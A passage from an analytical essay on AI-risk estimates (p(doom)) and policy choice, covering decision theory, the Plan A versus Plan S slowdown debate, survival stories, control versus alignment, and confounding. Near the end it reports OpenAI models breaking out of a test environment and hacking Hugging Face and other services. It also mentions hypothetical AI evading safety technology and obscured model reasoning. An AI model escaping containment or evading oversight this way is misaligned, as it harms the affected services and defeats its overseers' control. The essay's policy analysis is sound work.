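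Levi was replying to an objection in Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). Rabinowicz pointed out that being willing to take a bet together with an act is not the same as being willing to take the bet on its own. Someone who has any doubt that she will do *a* should hesitate to pay nearly the full prize for the bet. Levi answered that in his example, taking the bet and doing *a* is a single option under her control, so there is no room for doubt. This defends the example but makes it less like most real decisions, in which people sometimes fail to do what they have resolved to do.

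Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the view that people cannot assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. He gives the example of someone who will choose between red and white wine at dinner. That afternoon she may think the two equally likely, and nobody objects. If Spohn and Levi are right, her probabilities must vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she has decided, although she has received no evidence that would explain either change. Yet while deliberating, she can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol.

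If people can't assign probabilities to their own choices, they also can't assign them to events that depend on those choices. Hájek imagines deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Spohn accepts this sort of consequence, while Hájek considers it a problem for the view. A government considering a pause would likewise have no probabilities for next year's chip sales or anything else that a pause would affect.

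Hájek answers the argument about bets by denying that a probability is a betting rate. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but the chance to win a million dollars for doing so might keep him awake. Against Levi's main argument, he replies that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, and that even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which option is rational. He adds that someone who is certain that she won't order the white wine can still order it.

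Hájek's argument that such probabilities can exist is the stronger one. Ministers have plenty of evidence about what they will do, including their own past decisions, and Hájek finds a ban on them especially implausible for groups, which include governments and companies. He also points to theories that use these probabilities. In Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, for example, a person repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of her options as she works out their expected value, until the probability of one option approaches 100%.

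But a decision-maker who can have a p(doom) may still be unable to use it. Suppose the minister, whose risk is 30% if she races and 10% if she pauses, adopts the rule that she will pause if her p(doom) is above 20% and race otherwise. If she expects to race, her p(doom) is 30%, so she should pause under the rule. But once she expects to pause, it falls to 10%, so she should race, and she can't settle on either policy. She can avoid this problem by comparing the 30% with the 10%, because neither figure depends on what she expects to choose. Levi and Hájek can both accept that comparison, since Levi explicitly keeps the probabilities of consequences given each option.

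### Bystanders and decision-makers

Levi contrasts the person choosing between *a* and *b* with someone who can't control which happens and can only accept or refuse a bet on it. The second person may prefer one outcome, but unless she is prone to wishful thinking, her preference won't affect what she pays for the bet. She can assign probabilities to *a* and *b* as she would to the weather.

Most people's decisions don't affect whether governments race or pause. A woman of 40 deciding how much to save for her old age cares whether a catastrophe will come first. Her savings won't affect what the American and Chinese governments do, so the risk is the same however much she saves. The baseline risk is also her conditional risk under each option, and she can use it in her calculation. The president can't use it to decide whether to pause, because the options carry different risks.

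A small country's government may be a bystander in one decision and not in another. It can use its baseline risk to decide how much food to stockpile, because the stockpile has almost no effect on whether the great powers race. But to decide whether to join a treaty, it needs to estimate the risk with and without its signature.

The same goes for individuals. Suppose the woman of 40 works on AI policy, and her choice of job could change the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. That change is too small to matter for her pension. But with 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so she has good reason to consider how each job would change the risk when she chooses between them.

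## How people with the same baseline can favour different policies

Three hypothetical people, Paula, Ivan and Rachel, each think there is a 20% chance of a pause, a 50% chance of iterative deployment and a 30% chance of a race. But they disagree about how likely each policy is to end with humanity permanently losing control to AI.

| | Risk under a pause | Risk under iterative deployment | Risk in a race | Baseline risk | Safest policy |
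|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paula | 10% | 30% | 50% | 32% | pause |
| Ivan | 50% | 20% | 40% | 32% | iterative deployment |
| Rachel | 40% | 36% | 20% | 32% | race |

Each baseline is the average of that person's three risks, weighted by the chance of each policy:

- Paula: 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 2% + 15% + 15% = 32%
- Ivan: 0.2 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 10% + 10% + 12% = 32%
- Rachel: 0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 36% + 0.3 × 20% = 8% + 18% + 6% = 32%

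The three have the same p(doom), but Paula considers a race five times as dangerous as a pause, while Rachel considers a pause twice as dangerous as a race. The exact match is contrived, but countless other sets of risks would also average 32%, because a baseline fixes only the average of the risks under the three policies.

One way to tell the three people apart is to ask how news would change their baseline p(doom). Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty, and all three raise their estimate of the chance of a pause to 60%, leaving 25% for iterative deployment and 15% for a race. Paula's baseline falls to 21%, while Ivan's rises to 41% and Rachel's to 36%.

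If all three consider the cost of delay small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, each will favour the policy they think safest.

### What the three might believe

Paula's figures make sense if safety research advances quickly during a delay. A five-year pause would remove most of the danger if researchers could solve most of the alignment problem in that time, but little if they needed centuries. Models of how long to delay depend heavily on how fast safety research advances.

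Ivan may think that researchers can learn the most important lessons only from more capable systems. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, gives the example of a long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety researchers might have had to throw away most of their work from that pause. The co-author also thinks that solving alignment well enough could take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, but that large numbers of capable AI systems might do it far sooner. Someone who expects lessons from current models to carry over well, and human researchers to be fast enough, would see less reason to keep building more capable systems.

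Rachel may expect careless rivals to overtake anyone who slows down. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano thought that pausing large training runs only in the West, while factories kept making new chips, would have an ambiguous effect on catastrophic risk. Development could move to countries with laxer rules, and developers could later catch up quickly using the chips that had accumulated. People who expect rivals to stop too don't have this reason to race.

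How long an agreement lasts also matters. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, notes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before breaking down over Ukraine, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes *Freeing Thucydides*, which gives a reason to hope that a deal on AI would become more stable with time. Countries often distrust a rising rival because it cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises later, and powerful AI systems might be able to enforce those promises.

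Ivan and Rachel both consider a pause more dangerous than a race, so they must think a pause adds to the danger rather than just postponing it. The slowdown plan's co-author describes how an early or badly governed slowdown could use up the political will for a better one, let rivals close the gap, and leave the world with more chips, so that AI would advance faster once development resumed.

Even so, the co-author thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none, and puts the chance of a "great future" at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year one and 95% with a well-run one. By these estimates, going from a crude slowdown to a well-run one raises the chance more (45 points) than going from none to a crude one (30 points). Two people may disagree about "a slowdown" only because they are imagining different ones.

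### Christiano's tenfold cut

Real disputes are harder to follow than the one between Paula, Ivan and Rachel, because people rarely state all their conditional risks. Christiano's 2023 post defends responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company specifies which dangerous capabilities would require stronger protections and commits to pausing if it can't put them in place. He estimated that a very good policy of this kind, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk.

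He expected developers to see signs of dangerous capabilities before anything catastrophic happened. Under the policy, they would then either manage the danger or pause. He worried most that companies wouldn't adopt good policies or carry them out properly. He thought a lasting, enforced worldwide pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk further, but would have serious drawbacks and be politically difficult. He didn't want it to be the only option.

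A commenter called the tenfold figure wild. They thought the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that a delay of a few years was unlikely to change it. They forecast that a strong international treaty, if it came into force, would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe (which they did not define) from about 60% to about 50%.

Whether a tenfold cut removes more risk than a cut of a sixth depends on the starting level. From 60%, a tenfold cut would remove 54 percentage points. Christiano did not state a baseline in the post, but he remarked that even after such a cut, people could reasonably complain about private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction, which suggests a starting level of around 10%. From there, a tenfold cut would remove nine points, slightly fewer than the commenter's ten. By the formula for comparing two policies, the two measures would then be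 worth about the same, provided that both people had the same catastrophe in mind. The commenter's 60% is not a baseline, since it is the risk without a treaty in worlds where governments could have had one.

Christiano and the commenter were also partly describing different policies. Christiano replied that his estimate assumed international coordination to regulate AI, and that very good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. The commenter had taken "very good" to mean roughly the best 5% of policies people could realistically hope for.

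After clearing this up, they still disagreed about how much a pause of many years and a thousandfold increase in safety effort could achieve. The commenter first guessed that the extra effort would remove at most about 5% of the risk, then raised this to about 20%. Christiano strongly disagreed that so much time and effort would achieve so little. Another participant suggested that regulation of nuclear power, medicines and workplaces might have reduced harm tenfold or more. This persuaded the commenter to expect more of strong AI regulation, but only enough to divide the risk by 1.25 instead of 1.15. In March 2026 the commenter added a note to the original comment withdrawing the forecast of a fall from 60% to 50%.

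### Plan A and Plan S

A newer dispute concerns two ways of slowing down. *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of Plan A, the slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree on. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

As Alexander explains it, the two countries would first trace the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The forecasters expect them to find about 98.5% of the chips. Companies would then train more capable models, up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. They would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. They would keep those systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment. Developers would go on to superintelligence only once they were very confident that it would be aligned.

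Eli Lifland and his co-authors on the scenario also describe an alternative, Plan S, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises as "Shut It All Down" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Lifland is most sympathetic to a version that halts progress in AI capabilities for at least three to five years, then resumes it much more slowly than Plan A would. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would also begin by halting dangerous advances.

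Lifland considers Plan S a big improvement on racing but worse than Plan A, mainly because he doubts that a deal would last. He estimates, with wide uncertainty, a roughly 35–40% chance that an international slowdown or pause dissolves or becomes much less effective within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely. If a deal collapsed after three years, people would already have used improved AI systems for a lot of alignment research under Plan A, whereas under Plan S they would have gained time but done much less useful work.

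Lifland also sees an advantage in Plan S, which is that a halt is simpler, so governments are less likely to get it wrong. Under Plan A, they might misjudge the danger and let companies advance too fast. If the risk of decline were very low, he would consider the plans close in value, and Plan S possibly better.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the durability of the deal. Suppose someone gives the following risks of permanently losing control to AI:

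| | If the deal holds | If the deal declines |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 15% | 30% |
| Plan S | 10% | 45% |

If the chance of decline is 37.5% under either plan, the middle of Lifland's range, the overall risk is about 21% under Plan A and 23% under Plan S. If the chance of decline is only 10%, the risk is 16.5% under Plan A and 13.5% under Plan S. Plan A has the lower risk only when the chance of decline is above 25%. So two people could accept all four numbers in the table and still choose different plans because they disagree about how long governments keep agreements.

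Lifland's critics mostly dispute other points, including how safe Plan A would be even if the deal held. One critic thinks Plan S would be much easier to achieve because it needs only a simple rule against training new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour, and cites human cloning as a technology people have managed to hold back. Under Plan A, regulators must keep judging what is safe enough while companies maintain their momentum, and nobody knows yet how to write rules that reliably separate good safety arguments from bad ones. The critic thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments prove surprisingly competent.

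Another critic doubts that the plan's methods could contain AI that outperforms top experts, or that dozens of companies would apply them properly for years. For instance, companies might train models in ways that make the models' written reasoning a less reliable guide to what they are doing. The critic also expects AI to help little with the hardest parts of alignment research, and therefore thinks the extra capability would add more danger than progress.

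In the example, someone persuaded by these arguments might put the risk under Plan A at 30% instead of 15%, even if the deal holds. Plan S would then be safer unless the chance of decline were above 57%. That person could accept Lifland's estimate of 35–40% and still prefer Plan S.

Lifland suspects decline is more likely under Plan S, because better AI could provide technologies that stabilise the agreement, though he isn't confident. The critic who doubts the containment methods thinks advancing AI might instead weaken a deal, because "no new AI" is a more natural place for rivals to stop than a ceiling that keeps rising.

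Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI systems to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct conclusion is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts people would listen. But he doesn't consider Plan A hopeless, because it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

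People also disagree about hardware. Plan A allows companies to build many more chips, partly so that they can use safer but less efficient ways of training AI. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study the fire. If the deal fails, the extra computing power could make AI progress far faster than it would otherwise have been.

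Under Plan A, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its machines there, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Someone who finds this implausible should assign Plan A a higher risk if the deal declines.

One reader suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, along with many of the chips. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it could make cheating more rewarding, because a secret project with 100,000 chips might eventually gain a decisive advantage in a world that had halted, while it would gain little in a world full of advanced AI.

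The two sides also disagree about what people would do with extra decades. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed using the time to raise human intelligence and leaving the decision about superintelligence to those smarter people. One of the scenario's authors replied that most people would be very unlikely to adopt such enhancement even within 60 years, and that if only some did, they might use their abilities to race, but still called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

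In this exchange, neither Lifland nor his critics gave a baseline p(doom). Daniel Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A commenter who wanted to restrict the publication of AI research gave a 98% chance of extinction or the loss of any real human control if the major companies continue much as they have. Both estimates are conditional risks, so the dispute doesn't show that people with the same baseline favour different policies. But if Lifland and his critics found that their baselines were identical, they would still have the same disagreements.

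### Different reasons to expect survival

People also arrive at the same p(doom) by different routes. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity might survive for the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to such AI.
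- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any powerful AI that aims to do so.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate p(doom) by multiplying the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices.

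They imagine an "alignment fan" who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, which makes their p(doom) 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A "ban fan" swaps two of the numbers, giving a cultural plateau 50% and alignment 20%. The ban fan's p(doom) is also 21.6%, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

The ban fan has more to gain from a ban than the alignment fan. If humanity fails to ban dangerous research, the alignment fan puts the risk at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%, and the ban fan puts it at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43.2%. A successful ban removes all of this risk by definition, because it has to last for thousands of years to count as a cultural plateau. A five-year pause would not qualify.

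Smaller improvements also differ in value. Raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points would lower the alignment fan's p(doom) by 4.3 points, but the ban fan's by only 2.7. For a ten-point rise in the chance of a ban, the figures are reversed. But ten points may be much easier to gain in one area than in the other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore say that the best strategy depends both on which survival stories are likely and on how much people can change their likelihood.

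People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can favour different policies because they expect humanity to survive for different reasons. If AI progress is going to plateau, safety researchers can concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation. People who put their hopes in oversight have reason to favour investment in tools that detect and disable dangerous systems. Those who put their hopes in alignment have reason to favour research into AI goals, and perhaps also treating AI systems well and giving them rights, so that the systems have less reason to fight humans.

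The most surprising advice is for people who hope for a ban, because the authors think that accidents are one of the most likely causes of a ban. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city survives, nobody intervenes, and by 2040 companies have built a system that evades the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the shock might have led to a ban.

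Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, and they point out that preventing one may have little effect on the chance of a ban and spares its victims in any case. People who hope for a ban may also have reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for damage afterwards over licences that require companies to show that a model is safe before release. An alignment fan with the same p(doom) would have less reason to give up licences for such rules.

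### Disagreements about values

All these disputes concern what a policy would do. People can also disagree about how much they care about its results, and more evidence about AI or Chinese politics may not settle that. If two people agreed on the risk under each policy and would still choose different ones, they are probably disagreeing about values.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, separates two kinds of objection. Some are reasons to expect that the plan would fail to achieve its goals. Others are reasons to expect that it would destroy things the critic personally cares about. Even a perfect answer to only the first kind may leave the critic as opposed as before.

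*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes a similar distinction. Some people would want to stop AI progress even if it were safe, and it replies that AI could bring enormous benefits. That disagreement is largely about values. Its disagreement with people who think progress can never be safe is about facts, since it holds that alignment looks very hard but solvable.

A single objection can combine a prediction and a value judgement. The commenter who wanted to restrict the publication of AI research expected this to delay superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad anyway. Even if evidence showed that the public would judge the risks just as well under the restrictions, the author could still object to the censorship.

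The choice between Plan A and Plan S can also depend on which outcomes people count as catastrophes. Another of Lifland's critics accepts that Plan S may be modestly worse at preventing extinction, but thinks it is better at preventing permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives with only "breadcrumbs" of the reachable universe. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A carries a 10% risk of extinction and an 85% risk of disempowerment, while Plan S carries risks of 12% and 50%. Someone who cares only about extinction should choose Plan A, but someone who considers disempowerment at least a tenth as bad as extinction should choose Plan S. For that person, reducing the risk of disempowerment by 35 points is worth at least as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 3.5 points, which outweighs Plan S's 2 extra points of extinction risk.

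## How people with different baselines can favour the same policy

Suppose Hana and Omar share Paula's estimates that the risk of permanently losing control to AI is 10% under a pause, 30% under iterative deployment and 50% in a race. Hana trusts governments to act, so she thinks a pause is 80% likely and the other two policies 10% likely each. Her baseline risk is 8% + 3% + 5%, or 16%. Omar thinks a pause is 5% likely, iterative deployment 15% and a race 80%, so his baseline is 0.5% + 4.5% + 40%, or 45%.

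Omar's p(doom) is nearly three times Hana's, yet both think a pause is 40 percentage points safer than a race. They disagree only about what governments will do. Hana could still choose different work from Omar. She could help write the rules for a pause she thinks is coming, while he might think campaigning for a pause is hopeless and try to make the race less dangerous.

Kokotajlo's views on Plan A show how a forecast can change without affecting a recommendation. He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. He puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even if the plan is carried out. Suppose the risk without the plan is 60%, in line with his view that loss of control is currently more likely than not. The baseline would then be about 58% if the plan has a 5%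 chance and 51% if it has a 20% chance, but in both cases adopting the plan would cut the risk from 60% to 15%. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to the legal site Lawfare, and he still recommends it.

### Different risks in the same order

People can also disagree about how dangerous each policy is and still rank the policies the same way. The optimist and the pessimist below both see a 20% chance of a pause, a 50% chance of iterative deployment and a 30% chance of a race.

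| | Risk under a pause | Risk under iterative deployment | Risk in a race | Baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1% | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Pessimist | 60% | 75% | 90% | 76.5% |

Even under a pause, the pessimist puts the risk at 15 times what the optimist expects under a race. But both would choose to pause if pausing had no downsides.

If a pause itself does harm, two people can rank the policies' risks in the same order and still disagree about pausing. Compared with iterative deployment, a pause lowers the optimist's risk by one percentage point and the pessimist's by 15. The optimist will therefore accept a pause that does up to 1% as much harm as a catastrophe, and the pessimist will accept one that does up to 15% as much. Both will favour a pause that does 0.5% as much. Gloor relied on this kind of agreement when he defended a pause by assuming a risk of 5%, although his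 own estimate was 70%.

Something similar may explain why people with different baselines signed Plan A. The AI Futures Project names six authors, including Kokotajlo and Greenblatt. Greenblatt has put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 35%, whereas Kokotajlo thinks overall that people will not solve the problems in time. Part of that gap may come from different political forecasts, as with Hana and Omar, since real disagreements rarely involve only one kind of difference.

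### Measures that pass at almost any risk

Some measures are so cheap that people hardly need to agree on the risk to support them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Suppose preventing one death is worth $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies usually assume. The budget is then worth its cost if it prevents 8.4 expected deaths a year. With 8 billion people alive, it would have to lower the yearly chance of human extinction by only about one in a billion. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in 10,000 over the next century, or about one in a million a year, needs to believe only that the office would remove a thousandth of that risk.

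Winter and Bullock (2026) go much further in *Radical Optionality*. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate it well, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth the money if it had a 5% chance of helping with such an important technology.

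This argument works only if the measure is unlikely to do harm. When the expected benefit is one part in a billion, an equally small chance that a testing office gives people false confidence in a dangerous model would cancel it. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but the case for a very cheap policy depends almost entirely on whether it helps or harms.

Other measures pass because they help with problems besides AI. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make it harder to build a biological weapon whether or not the attacker used AI. If these other benefits exceed the cost, C in the formula is negative, and the measure is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk from AI.

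IFP looked for policies of this sort after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found the risks uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and proposed 23 measures that it thinks would do some good even if those risks prove unlikely. The measures include stronger defences against cyberattacks and ways for countries to verify what others are doing with their AI chips.

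But IFP also wants enough electricity and data centres to keep the United States ahead in AI. It argues that a longer lead would give the country more time to manage the risks. Someone who expects the extra computing power to speed up a race would not consider this a low-regret policy.

IFP also suggests setting thresholds in advance, so that companies would shift resources away from the riskiest automated research only if it reached a dangerous level. It hopes this would help people who disagree about whether AI will ever reach that level. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of AI crossing the threshold expects the rule to impose little burden, while someone who puts the chance at 90% expects to need the protection. They can support the same rule if they agree about what companies should do once AI crosses the threshold, just as Hana and Omar agree about a pause but disagree about whether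 one will happen.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025 two groups published very different accounts of AI's future. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence soon leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity, which changed society profoundly but gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor give no p(doom) because they think nobody has a sound basis for one. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies proved wrong.

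That summer, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk magazine published in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues.

The five authors agree that nobody has solved alignment. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

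They would also require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors would evaluate systems during and after training, whistleblowers would have stronger protection, and outside researchers would be protected from legal action over their safety work. Governments would build up technical expertise and watch for any company that secretly uses AI to improve its AI very rapidly. Resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, is central to Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals, but the statement mentions it only briefly, as something the spread of AI may strengthen by helping defenders.

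People with different baselines sometimes support the same measure for different reasons. *AI 2027* predicts that automated AI research will cause an explosion in capabilities, while Kapoor and Narayanan think a lack of real-world data, among other things, could hold it back. Both favour making information about this research public, because secrecy would be dangerous during an explosion and the information would be useful even without one.

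Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with *AI 2027* about what would keep very advanced AI safe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* predicts that other controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it treats alignment as essential. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims, including that control is enough and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

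This disagreement matters most for policies that would help in the future one group expects but do harm in the future the other expects. Kapoor and Narayanan favour releasing AI models openly, with some caution, to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose open release lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5% if AI remains a normal technology, but raises it from 40% to 50% if superintelligence arrives soon. Open release then reduces the overall risk only for people who think the chance of early superintelligence is below about 5%.

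Limits on who can obtain powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but Kapoor and Narayanan think such limits would make ordinary AI more dangerous by leaving society dependent on a few companies' models. They doubt that policymakers can resolve this conflict by compromising.

### Between 1% and 99%

In the LessWrong post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, harsimony thinks it plausible that AI has more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That would already make it the most important existential risk, because the others seem less likely than 1%. Harsimony argues that finding out where the figure lies between 1% and 99% would not change priorities much, since people need to try as many safety projects as possible anyway, and challenges readers to name a project worth considering if the risk is 90–99% but not if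 it is 1–10%, or the reverse.

A commenter who works on prioritisation said their experience was the opposite, and they would rather have robust, widely credible figures than billions of dollars for reducing risk. Whether to race, for instance, depends on how the danger of an accidental catastrophe compares with that of someone else misusing AI. The commenter quoted Holden Karnofsky, who is prominent in effective altruism. He suggested that funders could promote international coordination if alignment is very hard, or speed up the countries and companies most likely to act wisely if it isn't.

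Karnofsky's second suggestion seems to answer harsimony's challenge, because speeding up careful developers makes sense only if alignment is fairly easy. In reply, harsimony said that knowing the risk is above 1% is enough to tell which measures help and which do harm, since in a perfect world a risk that high would make everyone very cautious.

But caution does not always favour the same policy. Suppose racing would cut five percentage points from the chance that a hostile state permanently rules the world, but increase the chance of accidentally losing control to AI by half. Assume also that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of an accident without a race is 2%, racing adds one point to it and is worthwhile. If the chance is 40%, racing adds 20 points and does much more harm than good. Both accident figures are within harsimony's range, though they are risks under a policy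 of not racing rather than baselines.

Another commenter agreed that precision beyond the order of magnitude probably doesn't matter, but noted that people disagree even about the order of magnitude. The commenter added that the largest risk is not necessarily the best one to work on, because "you need to multiply by the amount of change you think you can have". harsimony agreed with this second point, and knew of no work that tried to estimate how much different projects would reduce p(doom).

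### When the agreement ends

The optimist and the pessimist both favour a pause when it does 0.5% as much harm as a catastrophe. If it does 5% as much harm, the optimist switches to iterative deployment, while the pessimist still favours a pause.

A new option can divide them too, even if the drawbacks of a pause stay small. Suppose slow, closely supervised development would have no extra drawbacks, and the optimist puts its risk at 1.2% and the pessimist at 70%. The optimist will prefer it to a pause, because the extra 0.2 points of risk matter less than the drawbacks of pausing, but the pessimist won't. Hana and Omar are harder to divide because they share the same risk estimates. If they also have the same values, they will both change their minds at the same point as the drawbacks of a pause grow, and a new option will divide them only if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

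In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest step. But they demand much stronger reasons for measures that restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limit companies because of what others might do with their products, or bypass the normal democratic process. They worry that licences for AI models would lead to a permanent expansion of government power. Someone who agrees with them about auditing could therefore find them firmly opposed to licensing.

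Plan A asks for much more than the joint statement published eight months earlier. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train AI, and governments would hold back capabilities because of dangers that mostly lie in the future. This counts as an extraordinary intervention under Kapoor and Narayanan's first test. But Kokotajlo also wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders so that nobody has a monopoly on powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan share his worry about concentrated power, so they might like some parts of the plan more than others.

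People who agree on preparing to regulate may disagree once governments have to decide whether to regulate. Winter and Bullock expect optimists and pessimists to agree on building the capacity to regulate, even if they later disagree about how to use it. But someone who expects a government to misuse its new powers should count that harm against creating them, and the harm may be large even if the measure costs little money.

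How much time is left also affects whether modest measures seem adequate. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do virtually everything as well as top humans was 2030. By July 2026, he expected AI to take over AI research entirely by the end of 2028. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are already appearing.

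Governments have been slow to adopt even the measures both sides support. California and New York have passed transparency laws, but in their 2026 essay Kapoor and Narayanan could point to no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours. They had earlier warned that if people couldn't achieve these relatively easy measures, there was little hope for the far more radical ones favoured by those worried about imminent superintelligence.

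## What it means to condition on a policy

Hana and Omar both put the risk under a pause at 10%, but "the risk under a pause" can mean two things. On the evidential reading, it is the risk in worlds where a pause happens, a world being one of the ways things might turn out for all anyone knows. A forecaster who heard that a pause had begun would change her p(doom) to this figure. On the causal reading, it is what the risk would be if someone with the power to order a pause did so. The two readings often give the same number, but when they don't, someone can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose a policy that achieves nothing or reject one that works.

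### A pause that changes nothing

Suppose the world is as likely to be well governed as badly governed. The risk of permanently losing control to AI is 10% if it is well governed and 60% if it is badly governed, and pausing makes no difference to either figure. But competent governments are fond of pauses. A pause happens in 80% of well-governed worlds and only 10% of badly governed ones. In a thousand such worlds, the results would be:

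| | Worlds with a pause | Catastrophes among them | Worlds without a pause | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well governed | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Badly governed | 50 | 30 | 450 | 270 |
| All | 450 | 70 (about 16%) | 550 | 280 (about 51%) |

Pausing has no effect on risk in this table. The bottom row shows a risk 35 percentage points lower in the worlds with a pause because most of those worlds are well governed.

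Statisticians call this confounding. A common cause, here good government, affects both whether people adopt a policy and how things turn out. Comparing worlds that are governed equally well removes the confounding. The risk is 10% in well-governed worlds and 60% in badly governed ones, with or without a pause, so 350 of the thousand worlds would end in catastrophe whether all of them paused or none did.

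The doctor's figures for the operation could have the same flaw. If she took the 10% and the 30% from hospital records, and surgeons operate mainly on patients strong enough to cope, some of the gap comes from differences in the patients' health rather than from the surgery.

### Pauses that follow bad news

Confounding can also make a useful pause look dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had paused would have had reason to worry more, even though the pause itself probably reduced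 the risk a little.

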